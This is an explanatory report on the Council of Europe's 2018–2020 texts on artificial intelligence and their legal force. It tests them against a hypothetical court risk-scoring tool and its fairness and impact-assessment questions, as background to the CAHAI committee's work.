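# The Council of Europe texts on AI that the CAHAI committee built on, 2018 to 2020

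## Who wrote the texts, in what order, and what force each has

The Council of Europe is a human rights organisation of European states, based in Strasbourg. Between 2018 and 2020 it produced five texts relevant to artificial intelligence (AI): a modernised data protection treaty, an ethical charter for courts, a declaration on manipulation by algorithms, a recommendation by its Commissioner for Human Rights, and a recommendation to governments on algorithmic systems. From September 2019 to December 2021 a committee of government experts, the Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI), studied whether the organisation could create a legal framework specifically for AI, and was instructed to take existing texts into account. The five texts share much of their vocabulary but differ in who issued them and in what happens when a government ignores them.

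### The organisation and its bodies

Ten governments founded the Council of Europe in London in May 1949. Its tasks under its Statute (Council of Europe, 1949) include "the maintenance and further realisation of human rights and fundamental freedoms", but exclude national defence. It is separate from the European Union, though their memberships overlap. When the Council of Europe published its leaflet *CAHAI Ad Hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence*, 27 of its 47 members also belonged to the EU. It has had 46 members since Russia's exclusion in March 2022. All of them have joined the European Convention on Human Rights (ECHR), the treaty that the European Court of Human Rights applies.

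The Statute provides for two organs. The Committee of Ministers, made up of the member states' foreign ministers with one vote each, takes the decisions. The ministers' Deputies do most of its business between the ministers' sessions. The Parliamentary Assembly, which the Statute calls the Consultative Assembly, debates and sends its conclusions to the ministers. The Assembly cannot make rules for states.

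Two of the five texts come from other parts of the Council of Europe. The European Commission for the Efficiency of Justice (CEPEJ), an expert body on how courts function, wrote the charter for courts. The Commissioner for Human Rights, an independent office-holder, issued a recommendation in her own name.

### What each kind of text can require

Of these forms, only a treaty creates new legal duties, and only for states that accept it. Convention 108+, the one treaty among the five texts, is the 1981 data protection convention (Convention 108) as amended by a 2018 protocol. The Committee of Ministers adopted the protocol on 18 May 2018 and opened it for signature on 10 October, when 21 states signed. Ratification, the step by which a state agrees to be legally bound, was much slower. The state-by-state record in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Protocol amending the Convention for the Protection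 of Individuals* shows that no state had ratified by the day CAHAI was created, and that ten had by 17 December 2020, the date of CAHAI's Feasibility Study on whether and how to regulate AI.

The protocol needs 38 ratifications to enter into force. Moldova supplied the thirty-fourth on 15 May 2026, according to the Council of Europe's *Republic of Moldova Becomes the 34th State to Ratify the Convention 108+* (2026), and the November edition of the Council of Europe's *Recent Changes for Treaties* (2026) adds none. So the one treaty on the list is still not in force, eight years after it opened for signature, and the 1981 text goes on binding its parties in the meantime. A state can choose to apply the new rules early. Bulgaria and Norway did so from 1 February 2019, and Lithuania, Estonia and Cyprus followed in 2020. (Norway has still not ratified.)

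The other four texts are soft law, meaning official texts that guide states without binding them. The weightiest kind is a recommendation from the Committee of Ministers to member states, which records a policy that the governments have agreed to share. Formally, the Statute requires every representative who casts a vote to vote in favour, and those votes must amount to a majority of all the seats. Even so, recommendations are not binding, as the Council of Europe's *Information on Committee of Ministers' adopted texts*, a guide on its website, confirms. Article 15 of the Statute lets the ministers ask governments how they have acted on a recommendation, but sets no penalty for a poor answer or for not answering. The Council of Europe's *Recommendation CM/Rec(2020)1 on the human rights impacts of algorithmic systems* (2020), the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation for short, makes such a request,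 asking governments to "report domestically and within the Committee of Ministers on the measures taken".

The Algorithmic Systems Recommendation mentions some duties that bind states, but those duties come from the ECHR. For example, its preamble recalls the obligation of states "to refrain from human rights violations, including through algorithmic systems". States would owe that obligation even if the ministers had never adopted the recommendation. A person who believes that a public authority's software has violated their rights can rely on the ECHR, in the end before the court in Strasbourg, but cannot bring a case there for breach of the recommendation. Where the recommendation goes beyond the ECHR, it only gives advice. It says, for instance, that states should consult the people whom a system is likely to affect at every stage of the system's life, and the ECHR contains no rule in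 those terms.

The same ministers also issue declarations, in which they ask less of states than in recommendations. Article 15 names treaties and recommendations but not declarations, and it provides for the ministers to request a report only on a recommendation. In the Manipulation Declaration of 13 February 2019, the ministers warned of automated systems that can predict people's choices and influence their emotions and thoughts. They then called on states to consider additional protective frameworks, according to Digital Watch's *Council of Europe adopts declaration on manipulative capabilities of algorithmic processes*. A government can meet that request by considering such a framework, even if it decides against it.

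The CEPEJ Charter of December 2018 ranks lower formally. The Committee of Ministers did not vote to make its principles a common policy of governments. They take effect where a justice ministry, a court or a software company adopts them, for instance by writing them into a contract, and a court that disregards them breaks no rule. The Charter may still matter more in practice than its formal rank suggests, because the CEPEJ wrote it for courts that are buying software and need criteria they can use.

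*Unboxing AI*, which the Commissioner published on 14 May 2019, is also labelled a "recommendation", which causes some confusion because it is not a recommendation under Article 15. Governments did not vote on it and do not have to report to the ministers about it. Its authority comes from the Commissioner's office. The Commissioner can say things that 47 governments might not have agreed to say together, but none of those governments has agreed to anything in the paper. In the Parliamentary Assembly, a recommendation is a proposal from parliamentarians to the ministers, who should answer within six months where possible.

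| Text | Date | Author | Addressee | Force |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convention 108+ | Adopted 18 May 2018, open for signature from 10 October 2018 | States, by treaty | States that join, some of them outside Europe | Binding on its parties once in force; 34 of the 38 ratifications it needs by May 2026 |
| CEPEJ Charter | December 2018 | CEPEJ | Public bodies and companies that build or use AI for courts, and lawmakers | Soft law; voluntary adoption |
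| Manipulation Declaration | 13 February 2019 | Committee of Ministers | Member states | Soft law; no reporting under Article 15 |
| *Unboxing AI* | 14 May 2019 | Commissioner for Human Rights | Member states | Soft law; no vote by governments |
| Algorithmic Systems Recommendation | 8 April 2020 | Committee of Ministers | Governments, with guidelines that also advise companies | Soft law; governments should report on what they have done |

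### From a parliamentary request to a committee

The first text came from the Parliamentary Assembly of the Council of Europe, which adopted Recommendation 2102, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017), on 28 April 2017. It covers care robots, brain–computer interfaces and internet governance as well as AI, but several of its requests resemble early versions of what followed. The Assembly wanted the ministers to finish modernising Convention 108 "without further delay". It proposed guidelines on common standards for courts that use AI, on software designed to persuade, and on the transparency of profiling. It also insisted that responsibility for an act always lies with a human being, so that nobody could escape liability by attributing the act to a machine's independent decision.

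It is harder to tell how much the Assembly caused. The ministers replied in October 2017 under the same title, *Technological convergence, artificial intelligence and human rights* (2017). They agreed with the "general thrust" and made few promises. Work on the data protection treaty was already well under way. In an appendix, the committee of the parties to Convention 108, known as the T-PD, complained that six years had passed since that work began. According to the reply, the T-PD would look more closely at AI in 2018 and 2019. The reply contains nothing specific on the proposal about courts, yet the CEPEJ adopted its Charter fourteen months later. The parliamentarians may have prompted the Charter, or they and the CEPEJ may have noticed the same software at about the same time.

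An expert study published in December 2017, DGI(2017)12, examined the human rights dimensions of automated data processing and their possible regulatory implications. According to a Council of Europe leaflet on algorithms, its main conclusion is that the growing use of algorithmic systems potentially affects all human rights. The Council of Europe (2024) lists the study under privacy and data protection in its catalogue of AI work, but that category is too narrow. If the study is right, a data protection treaty would not be enough, because a system that handles personal data lawfully can still lead to an unfair trial or the loss of a job.

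Convention 108+ opened for signature in October 2018. The CEPEJ Charter followed in December and the Manipulation Declaration in February 2019. Two weeks later, on 26 and 27 February, Finland, which then chaired the Committee of Ministers, held a conference in Helsinki with the Council of Europe called "Governing the Game Changer". Until then, each part of the organisation had mostly dealt with AI in its own field, such as justice or data protection. The conference drew these discussions together around human rights, democracy and the rule of law, which the organisation exists to protect.

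The foreign ministers met on 17 May 2019, three days after the Commissioner published *Unboxing AI*. The Council of Europe's press release *Artificial intelligence* (2019) says they agreed that AI was developing so fast that the organisation had to explore a legal framework. They told their Deputies to examine whether a framework was feasible and what it might contain. On 11 September the Deputies set up CAHAI to do that work.

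### CAHAI's instructions

The Deputies created CAHAI under Article 17 of the Statute, which lets the Committee of Ministers set up "advisory and technical committees". CAHAI could therefore study and propose, but the Committee of Ministers kept the decision on any treaty. CAHAI's terms of reference, the Council of Europe's *Ad hoc Committee on Artificial Intelligence (CAHAI)* (2019), ran until 31 December 2021. They required the committee to "examine the feasibility and potential elements" of a legal framework covering AI from its design to its use, to consult widely, and to submit a progress report by 31 May 2020.

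Each member state had one vote. Canada, the Holy See, Japan, Mexico, the United States, the EU and other international organisations could attend without voting, and companies and civil society groups could come as observers. The Commissioner for Human Rights and the Council of Europe's other committees could also send people, at their own expense and without a vote. The bodies that had written the earlier texts could therefore explain them, but could not vote on what the governments did with them.

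CAHAI had to "take into account the standards of the Council of Europe" on digital technologies, in particular on the basis of existing legal instruments, as well as "work undertaken by other Council of Europe bodies". Convention 108+ belongs to the first category. The CEPEJ Charter and *Unboxing AI* fit more naturally in the second, although the organisation's later catalogue lists both among its "standards". The duty was modest in either case, since CAHAI had to read and weigh each text but remained free to judge it inadequate. The committee also had practical reasons to start from existing work, as its 2020 budget allowed for only two three-day plenary meetings and one and a half secretariat posts.

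### The recommendation that ran alongside

When CAHAI first met, from 18 to 20 November 2019, four of the five texts existed. An information note that the Council of Europe (2019) prepared for its human rights steering committee a month earlier lists the CEPEJ Charter, the Manipulation Declaration and *Unboxing AI* among the organisation's work on AI to date. The note omits the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation because the ministers had not yet adopted it.

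The recommendation came from a separate committee of experts, MSI-AUT, which worked on what automated data processing and AI mean for human rights. The committee included academics; TU Delft's *Council of Europe Recommendations on Human Rights Impacts of Algorithmic Systems* (2020) names Seda Gürses as the university's representative. The committee published a draft before adoption, and ECNL (2020), a civil society organisation, reported that the final version incorporated its suggestions. The Ministers' Deputies adopted the recommendation on 8 April 2020, almost seven months after they had created CAHAI and eight months before CAHAI finished its Feasibility Study.

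The Committee of Ministers was thus running two projects on much the same subject. The organisation's leaflet on CAHAI distinguishes a specialised approach, in which each sector writes rules for its own field, from a cross-cutting one, which it assigns to CAHAI. The Algorithmic Systems Recommendation does not fit that division because it also covers every sector, public and private. By the time CAHAI wrote its study, governments had already adopted this general guidance on algorithms, but they had no general text with binding force. In the Recommendation's preamble, the ministers called the data protection standards of an existing treaty, Convention 108+, important, and added that the effects of algorithmic systems on human rights "are broader and call for additional protections".

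## Checking a system against the rules for personal data and for courts

A worked example helps show what the data protection treaty covers and where the "additional protections" would have to start. Suppose a criminal court is considering software that scores defendants' risk of reoffending. A private company has trained a model on ten years of police and court records. The model scores each defendant from 1 to 10 using about forty facts, such as earlier convictions, age, employment, postcode and questionnaire answers. A judge would see the score before deciding whether to hold the defendant in custody until trial, and again at sentencing. The judge would sign every decision. The company treats the weight of each fact as a trade secret.

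This court and this company are fictional, but *The Use of Artificial Intelligence in the Administration of Justice* (2026) lists sorting offenders into risk groups among current uses of AI in criminal justice. The best-known example is COMPAS, an American program that rates defendants from 1 to 10 using 137 questions. The study annexed to CEPEJ's *European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence in Judicial Systems* (2018) discusses COMPAS and HART, a British tool trained on Durham police records. HART was the only predictive tool for criminal trials in Europe that the study's experts had identified. *Implementation of the European Ethical Charter on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (Zlătescu and Zlătescu, 2019) describes a risk-based system for managing sentences in some Swiss cantons, though that system may not count as AI. The distinction doesn't matter under Convention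 108+, which covers the processing of personal data by any technique.

### Convention 108+, article by article

If the treaty is in force in the court's state, the court is the "controller", the body with decision-making power over the processing. The company is a "processor" if it runs the software on the court's behalf. The consolidated text, the Council of Europe's *Convention 108 Plus* (2018), defines both terms.

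Article 5 requires processing to be proportionate to a legitimate purpose. Protecting the public from further offences is a legitimate purpose, so the argument will be about whether the forty facts are "adequate, relevant and not excessive", as the article also requires. An earlier conviction for violence probably is. COMPAS also takes into account whether the defendant has a telephone at home, which a court would struggle to defend. The processing also needs a legal basis, either free consent or something else laid down by law. A defendant facing prison is hardly free to refuse, so the court needs a statute. Nobody may process data in a way that is incompatible with the purpose for which they collected it. The company could argue that training a model is a statistical purpose, which Article 5 treats as compatible if there are safeguards, but scoring a named defendant is harder to describe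 as statistics.

Article 6 sets stricter conditions for data on offences, criminal proceedings and convictions, which make up most of what the software uses. A state may allow such processing only if its law contains appropriate safeguards on top of the treaty's own, notably against discrimination. A general statute on court computing would not be enough. Article 6 may also cover postcodes, because it applies to personal data processed "for the information they reveal" about ethnic origin, and in a segregated city a postcode reveals a good deal about that. The company can reply that its model uses postcodes only to predict offending, and the wording allows both readings.

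Under Article 8 the court must tell defendants who is processing their data, the legal basis and purpose of the processing, the kinds of data used and who receives them. This duty does not apply to data obtained from someone other than the defendant if a law expressly prescribes the processing or if informing people would take disproportionate effort. The court would therefore have to tell defendants about the questionnaire, but perhaps not about the police records.

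Article 10 deals with accountability. Before processing starts, the court must examine its likely impact on defendants' rights and freedoms, which include liberty and a fair trial as well as privacy. It must design the processing to prevent or minimise interference with those rights, an approach known as privacy by design, and be able to demonstrate that it complies. The article does not require the court to publish its assessment or to consult anyone who might face the software. (Broader human rights impact assessments do ask for such things.)

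Article 11 lets states limit some of these duties to protect the independence of the judiciary, prosecute offences and execute penalties, provided that the exceptions are set out in law, necessary and proportionate. These exceptions can apply to the defendant's rights under Article 9, the information duties in Article 8 and the data quality rules in Article 5, but not to Article 6, the impact examination or the basic requirement of proportionality. Under Article 15, data protection authorities have no competence over courts "acting in their judicial capacity". This protects judges from outside pressure, but it also means that a defendant with a complaint about the score must take it to another judge.

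In January 2019 the T-PD, the treaty's committee, issued guidelines on AI that turn these articles into practical advice. Developers should examine the quality, origin and amount of the personal data they use, and remove what is redundant or marginal. Public buyers should use procurement to impose duties on suppliers, including being transparent, assessing effects on human rights beforehand, and watching for harm once the system is in use. The CEPEJ study, to which a member of the T-PD contributed, gives similar advice on data. The court should therefore demand the weights before it signs a contract, while it can still choose another supplier. For the judge, the guidelines would preserve "the freedom of human decision makers not to rely on the result" of an AI recommendation, as quoted in CAHAI's *Feasibility Study* (2020).

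### Where Article 9 stops

Article 9 gives defendants several rights, such as to see their data and to correct or erase data processed in breach of the treaty. Two others matter most for the risk score. Under paragraph 1(a), nobody should be subject to a decision that significantly affects them and is based "solely" on automated processing, unless their views are considered. Under paragraph 1(c), people can ask for the reasoning behind data processing when its results are applied to them.

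The first right probably does not help here, even though the software uses personal data and custody is a significant effect. The judge signs the decision and in law makes it, so it does not rest solely on the software. CAHAI objected that even a very limited human review could defeat the right in this way, including review by someone short of time or information, or inclined to trust the machine. A judge might, for example, have twenty custody hearings in one morning and see a risk score of 9 without access to the weights behind it. The CEPEJ study points out that a judge who departs from a prediction takes on more responsibility, which is a heavier burden where judges face election or personal liability.

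Even a fully automated decision could be lawful. Defendants have a right to have their views considered, but this doesn't entitle them to have a human decide. Paragraph 2 removes the right if a law authorises the decision and lays down suitable safeguards.

The right to know the reasoning is more promising because it does not depend on the word "solely", but it is uncertain how much the court would have to disclose. On a narrow reading, the court could describe in general terms which facts the model uses and what it calculates. On a broader reading, it would have to explain why this defendant scored 8 and what would have produced a 5. Only the broader reading would let a defence lawyer find a mistake. CAHAI observed that neither Convention 108+ nor the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) contains an explicit right to an explanation, and that scholars dispute whether the GDPR implies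 one. Convention 108+'s reference to results "applied to him or her" gives the broader reading some support, but a state could still restrict the right under Article 11.

In paragraph 85 of its study, CAHAI complained more broadly that existing law did not explicitly secure human oversight, technical robustness, transparency or explainability, whether or not a system uses personal data. A map used to direct police patrols may contain no personal data and still influence who gets arrested. Among the rights that CAHAI proposed for a future treaty, one still covers only decisions based solely on automated processing. Another would let people contest decisions that an AI system had only informed, including those informed by the risk score.

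Convention 108+ does not yet bind the court. The protocol can enter into force once every party to the 1981 convention has ratified it or, since 11 October 2023, with 38 parties. The Dutch Treaty Database records nine ratifications between April and November 2023, but the pace then dropped. Greece and Monaco ratified in March 2025, according to the Council of Europe's *Greece becomes the 32nd and Monaco the 33rd state*, and Moldova followed fourteen months later. At this rate, the four ratifications still needed could take years.

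### The CEPEJ Charter's five principles

The CEPEJ Charter is not binding, but it suits the case better in one respect, because it applies to software that only assists a judge. Its first principle, respect for fundamental rights, protects the right to a fair trial. This includes equality of arms, which means that neither side should be at an unfair disadvantage. According to the annexed CEPEJ study, the defendant should be able to challenge an algorithm's scientific validity, the weight of each factor and any wrong conclusions whenever a judge suggests that they might use it. The defendant cannot do so in this case because of the company's secrecy.

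The fourth principle, on transparency, is more flexible. Transparency is balanced against intellectual property, and a company can comply in several ways, from open source code to a plain-language explanation or an audit by independent experts. The company could therefore show its weights to an auditor, withhold them from the defence and claim to satisfy the principle, although under the study's approach the defence would have access. A court should follow the study, because an auditor checks the model in general and has no reason to look for the error in one defendant's file. American law has been more lenient. Zlătescu and Zlătescu report that the Wisconsin Supreme Court accepted the use of COMPAS as long as other evidence supported the result.

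Under the third principle, quality and security, data from judicial decisions should come from certified sources and should not be altered before the model is trained on them. Judges, lawyers and social scientists should help design the model. Authentic records can still mislead. The study describes how police find more crime in the neighbourhoods they watch most, and a model trained on their records will learn that pattern.

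The fifth principle is "under user control". Judges must be able to review the data used to produce a result and to depart from that result. The study gives the example of a judge who grants bail to a woman despite her risk of reoffending, because she has children to look after. Defendants must be told if AI has already processed their case, and they must be able to object so that a court hears the case directly.

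Non-discrimination, the second principle, is the hardest to check. It calls for particular care with sensitive data, including data on socio-economic background, which Article 6 of the treaty does not list. Questions about unpaid bills would need this care. But the principle does not define equal treatment, and the dispute over COMPAS was about how to define it. The news organisation ProPublica found that Black defendants who did not reoffend had received high-risk ratings more often than white defendants who did not. The company replied that the two groups were equally represented among people who did reoffend and whom the software had rated correctly.

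A tool can be equally accurate for two groups and still treat them differently. For example, two groups might each have 1,000 defendants. In both groups, 60% of the people whom the software labels high-risk go on to reoffend, and the software correctly labels 60% of all reoffenders.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Reoffend | 500 | 200 |
| Labelled high-risk | 500 | 200 |
| Correctly labelled | 300 | 120 |
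| Wrongly labelled | 200 | 80 |
| Share of non-reoffenders wrongly labelled | 200 of 500 (40%) | 80 of 800 (10%) |

Someone in group A who would never reoffend is four times as likely to get the high-risk label. When reoffending rates differ between groups, an imperfect tool cannot equalise all three measures. Somebody has to choose which measure matters most, and the CEPEJ study questions whether a private company should make that choice without institutional control.

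### Where risk scoring ranks

An appendix to the Charter sorts uses of AI in courts into four categories.

| Category | Examples |
|---|---|
| To encourage | Case-law search, chatbots that help people find legal information, forecasts of court budgets and staffing |
| Possible, with considerable methodological precautions | Compensation scales in civil cases, online dispute resolution, mapping where offences occur |
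| Only after further scientific study | Profiling judges, anticipating court decisions |
| Most extreme reservations | Profiling individuals in criminal cases, tying judges to the mass of earlier decisions |

The court's software belongs in the last category. The CEPEJ appendix cites criticism of COMPAS and HART by civil society groups and objects to the discriminatory effects of such tools. It also calls them deterministic, because a group's past behaviour can decide an individual's fate. European criminal justice aims at rehabilitation, which presupposes that people can change. Italian law bars expert opinions on an accused person's tendency to commit crime.

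Better accuracy would not answer that objection. The study reports that HART's predictions were 98% effective for low risk and 88% for high risk, but it does not judge the tool on efficiency alone. "Extreme reservations" falls short of a ban, but the appendix leaves little room for this approach because it calls for a different one to replace it. The appendix supports software that helps probation services gather information faster for humans to assess, and the court could buy that software without using the score.

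### From a checklist to 29 questions

The Charter ends with a one-page checklist. For each principle, the user ticks a box on a scale from full integration to none, and the column with the most ticks gives the result. This is a poor method because software that did well on four principles and failed completely on non-discrimination would be rated compatible. The CEPEJ describes the result as purely informative and no substitute for certification.

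In 2020 the CEPEJ studied whether certification of AI tools for courts was feasible. In December 2023 it instead adopted another self-assessment, though a much better one. CEPEJ's *Assessment Tool for the Operationalisation of the European Ethical Charter* (2023) has 29 main questions and no total score. Certain answers trigger a warning to reconsider deploying the system, for example if nobody can identify the cause of a discriminatory bias, or if the company's trade secret prevents an audit of the source code and so threatens a fair trial.

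Question 12, on decisions about deprivation of liberty, is surprisingly mild. It asks whether the system encourages release rather than incarceration and, if so, how the developers calibrated it, but a "no" produces no warning. A court that relied on these questions alone could miss the Charter's strongest reservation.

The answers also depend on who fills in the form, and a court can have the supplier complete it as part of a tender. In a copy completed for GIADA 2, a system for allocating cases, the judicial institution's own team and the supplier carried out the bias audit, without an independent auditor. The copy also records that users receive no clear indication that they are using AI, although the CEPEJ tool calls for one before deployment.

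Courts in France, Italy, Spain and Estonia began piloting the tool in September 2024. According to CEPEJ's *Reflections of the AIAB on the Use of Artificial Intelligence* (2025), a paper by its advisory board on AI, the designers had high-risk systems in mind, but the pilots started with low-risk ones such as transcription and case sorting. The pilots therefore provide little evidence of how the tool would handle a risk score.

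The same paper covers generative AI, which the Charter barely mentioned. The board found that general-purpose language models could give judges a first draft, often with fairly good sources but generally with those sources misinterpreted. It suggested a fixed procedure in which the judge first settles the essential points, the software works from standard prompts, and someone checks the draft against the judge's points. If the user skips a step, the software should give no answer. The CEPEJ has developed separate recommendations on generative AI in justice.

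None of these additions gives anyone the power to stop a court. The Charter suggests that independent authorities could periodically assess how far courts and companies follow it, but creates no such authority. CAHAI criticised soft law in general because its implementation "entirely relies on the goodwill of those involved", and warned that companies could use self-regulation to avoid binding rules. The CEPEJ study had instead argued in 2018 that merely adopting legislation on AI seemed futile because digital technology crosses borders. This is a fair objection to purely national laws, but a much weaker one to a treaty.

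## Assessing what an algorithm does to human rights

Convention 108+ covers personal data and the CEPEJ Charter covers courts, but the Manipulation Declaration, *Unboxing AI* and the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation apply to every sector. A welfare office or a social media company could use them, and so could the criminal court in the running case. The expert committee MSI-AUT worked on both the declaration and the recommendation, according to the Council of Europe's *MSI-AUT Committee of experts on Human Rights Dimensions of automated data processing*.

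### Prediction, persuasion and votes

The Council of Europe's *Declaration by the Committee of Ministers on the manipulative capabilities* (2019) describes how data collection can lead to manipulation. People give away data for small conveniences, often without knowing how much their devices collect. Machine learning systems trained on this data can then infer intimate details that nobody disclosed. A company or political campaign can use these to sort people into categories and send each of them the message most likely to work, a practice known as micro-targeting. The ministers feared that such messages could change what people feel, think and do, sometimes without their noticing.

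An election campaign, for example, might work out that 5% of voters are undecided and afraid of crime, and show crime stories only to them. Its opponents would not see the stories, so they could not rebut them. The ministers also warned of "political redlining", where a campaign ignores everyone except the people it is most likely to influence. They wanted states to examine their election rules, so that voters have comparable information across the political spectrum and are protected against unfair practices.

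Another request is that senior officials take up the problem, because it often falls between the mandates of existing authorities. States should also consider protection that goes beyond privacy, since targeting can affect a whole society, and assess whether democratic oversight of algorithmic tools needs stronger regulation. A firmer request is that states take "appropriate and proportionate measures" to ensure that effective legal guarantees exist against illegitimate interference.

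Such a guarantee is hard to write without a definition of manipulation. The declaration suggests that influence may be unacceptable if it is subliminal, exploits vulnerabilities or cognitive biases, or encroaches on independent decisions. A countdown clock on a shopping website also exploits a cognitive bias, but few people would want a human rights rule against it. The ministers left the question of where to draw the line to public debate. They also conceded that the effects "remain underexplored" and gave no estimate of how many votes or purchases these techniques change. The declaration is therefore more useful as a reason to investigate than as a standard for checking a system. It is of little use to the court, because the court's software classifies defendants and does not try to persuade them.

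### The Commissioner's ten steps

*Unboxing AI* is more practical and has a checklist as an annex. It covers ten areas, which the Council of Europe lists in the press release *Unboxing artificial intelligence* (2019): human rights impact assessment, public consultation, human rights standards in the private sector, transparency, independent oversight, non-discrimination, data protection, freedom of expression and assembly together with the right to work, remedies, and public understanding of AI. Impact assessment matters most because it can determine whether an authority may use a system at all.

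A human rights impact assessment is a structured check, before and during a system's use, of how it may affect people's rights. *Unboxing AI* recommends that national law require public authorities to assess every AI system they buy, build or use. The authority starts with a self-assessment before acquiring or developing the system. An independent oversight body or outside expert then reviews the system and helps track its risks over time. The review also covers the people who enter the data and interpret the results. In the running case, reviewers would have to find out whether the score predicts reoffending and what judges do when they see a score of 9.

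If the assessment reveals a real risk of a violation, the authority must set out how it will prevent or reduce that risk. An authority that already uses the system should suspend it until the safeguards are in place. If no safeguard would meaningfully reduce the risk, no public authority should use the system. The public should be able to read the assessment, including the outside reviewer's findings. An authority should not buy from a company whose insistence on trade secrecy obstructs the assessment or its publication. Authorities should also consult the public, at least when they buy a system and when they assess it.

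Dunja Mijatović, then Commissioner, returned to the subject in the Council of Europe's *Human rights by design* (2023), after an exchange with 30 heads and senior representatives of ombudsman offices, equality bodies and national human rights institutions. She wanted supervisory authorities to be independent and well resourced, with the power to handle complaints and to suspend a system that violates human rights. She doubted that data protection authorities could do this alone, because they rarely have the expertise or the mandate to deal with other rights. Judges might object that an outside body with that power would threaten their independence. One solution would be to let the body suspend the software but not interfere with any judgment.

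People can make little use of a remedy if they cannot find out how an algorithm treated them. In 2020 a court in Bologna ruled that a food-delivery company's algorithm for setting riders' access to work discriminated indirectly, but the company had not disclosed how it calculated the riders' statistics. The Commissioner's follow-up recommends giving courts and regulators the power to force such disclosure. It also supports reversing the burden of proof in discrimination complaints, so that whoever uses the algorithm would have to show that it did not discriminate. This would help a complainant who has only their own file and cannot prove a pattern of discrimination from it.

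### The recommendation from governments

MSI-AUT had thirteen members, including seven academics, officials from Switzerland, Slovenia and Greece, and a lawyer from the free-expression organisation ARTICLE 19. In *Responsibility and AI* (2019), Karen Yeung, one of the academics, examines who should answer for the harm that AI systems cause and discusses the problem of "many hands". In the running case, police officers recorded the arrests, the company chose the forty facts, the court bought the software and a judge relied on the score, so each of them can blame another.

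Yeung sets out several ways to allocate responsibility: to people who acted culpably, to people who took careless risks, or to whoever caused the harm, regardless of fault. Compulsory insurance is another possibility. She also separates responsibility for past harm from duties to prevent future harm. Prevention matters especially with algorithms because a system can do great harm in total while harming each person too little for anyone to seek a remedy. She concludes that states must hold those who develop and benefit from these technologies responsible for their adverse effects.

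The Algorithmic Systems Recommendation turns much of this into duties. It defines algorithmic systems as applications that perform tasks such as collecting, sorting and classifying data, drawing inferences, setting priorities, and making recommendations or decisions, "often using mathematical optimisation techniques". This definition, which CAHAI later drew on, is broad enough to include email spam filters, systems that do not learn, and systems that use no personal data. The company therefore could not avoid the guidelines by arguing that its model is too simple to count as AI.

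States should ensure that people can tell when an algorithmic system has taken or "aided" a decision that may significantly affect their rights. The word "aided" covers the risk score, which Article 9 of Convention 108+ probably does not. People should also receive an explanation of the system's reasoning, a hearing, a thorough review and the possibility of a non-automated decision, and nobody can make them waive these rights. If a defendant asked for a non-automated decision, the court could reply that a judge's decision already is one. It would be more useful to interpret this right as letting a defendant ask for a judge who has not seen the score.

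Companies have responsibilities whether or not their government acts. They should investigate how their systems might harm human rights, document what they do about it, keep human reviewers accessible and offer remedies, including collective ones. A small company has the same responsibility as a large one, though it can use simpler means if the possible harm is minor enough. These responsibilities follow the UN Guiding Principles on Business and Human Rights, which are also soft law and bind a company only where national law imposes the same duty.

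The ministers called for a precautionary approach, which CAHAI also took up. States should require the refusal of systems whose use creates a high risk of irreversible damage, or that are so opaque that human control and oversight become impractical. A public authority should also refuse a system if an impact assessment finds significant risks that nobody can reduce. The ministers asked states to hold public debates about which decisions in public services algorithms should never make, but their recommendation does not list prohibited uses.

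The two impact assessments are similar in outline but differ in their details.

| | *Unboxing AI* | Algorithmic Systems Recommendation |
|---|---|---|
| Who assesses | Public authorities | Public authorities and companies working for them; other companies as part of their own responsibilities |
| Which systems | All AI systems that public authorities buy, build or use | All systems with potentially significant effects on human rights, but mandatory only at high risk |
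| When | Before purchase or development, with later reviews | Before procurement, during development, at regular milestones and throughout use |
| Outside review | Part of every assessment | For high-risk systems |
| Publication | The assessment and the reviewer's findings | Assessments by or for states; for companies' high-risk systems, the results, with confidential material in an appendix for supervisors |
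| Trade secrets | No purchase if they obstruct the assessment | They "should not inhibit" an effective assessment |
| Risks that nobody can reduce | No use by any public authority | No use by any public authority |

The Commissioner's version is stricter on buying software and covers more of what public authorities do. The ministers' version also covers companies and is more exact about timing.

### A thousand people a year

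Suppose the software in the running case scores 50,000 defendants a year and wrongly rates 2% of them as high-risk. Under the Algorithmic Systems Recommendation, assessors should consider the severity, scale and likelihood of a possible violation. The scale of this error is 1,000 people a year. Its likelihood is 1 in 50 for each defendant, but it is almost certain to happen to somebody. Its severity depends on the judge, who may ignore the score or may keep the defendant in custody for months.

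A rate of 2% can also make the software seem more reliable than it is. If 4,000 defendants a year get a high-risk rating, the 1,000 errors mean that one in four of those ratings is wrong. The one-in-four figure is more useful to a judge who is considering a high-risk rating.

A more accurate algorithm can still make more errors if it is applied to more people. Suppose the justice ministry extends the software to 100,000 defendants and the company cuts the error rate to 1.5%. The software would then wrongly rate 1,500 people. The ministers' recommendation warns more generally that the number of errors grows with the number of people affected and that larger datasets do not automatically bring higher accuracy.

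Judges make mistakes too, so these figures can't establish whether the court would do better without the software. If judges working alone would wrongly treat 1,500 of the 50,000 defendants as dangerous, the software could spare some people from custody, but if they would make 600 such mistakes, it could add to the harm. Under the recommendation, authorities should therefore test high-risk systems against alternatives. That is difficult here because a defendant in custody has little chance to reoffend, so the court may never learn that a high rating was wrong.

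The court has to assess the software under either text, because the recommendation gives individual risk assessment by courts as an example of high risk. Under *Unboxing AI*, the court should not buy the software if the company's secrecy obstructs the assessment. Under the recommendation, the company could offer to show the weights to independent experts in confidence. Even then, a judge who sees a score of 9 without reasons has little control over how to use it, and nobody can give back months spent in custody. The court should therefore turn down the software as offered, and reconsider only if the company shows the weights to the defence as well as the experts.

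### What changed in the draft

MSI-AUT finished its draft of the Council of Europe's *Addressing the impacts of Algorithms on Human Rights* on 4 November 2019. Government representatives on the steering committee for media and the information society then reviewed it. In August, the digital rights organisation Access Now and the Wikimedia Foundation had sent joint comments on an earlier version. Access Now's *Experts are finished, politicians to deliver* (2019) lists their main requests, which included an explicit mention of freedom of assembly, mandatory impact assessments for public authorities' systems, and outside review by an independent body. They also wanted some of the text to follow the wording of *Unboxing AI*. The November draft mentioned freedom of assembly but limited mandatory assessments and independent review to high-risk systems.

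The T-PD objected to that threshold in the Council of Europe's *Opinion on the Draft Recommendation on the Human Rights Impact* (2019), pointing out that Article 10 of Convention 108+ requires an impact examination whatever the level of risk. It added that the draft did not seem to provide an assessment method. The ministers kept the threshold and left states to develop the methods together. In a state bound by Convention 108+, Article 10 would still cover systems that use personal data. The gap in coverage is widest for systems that use no personal data, which the recommendation was supposed to add.

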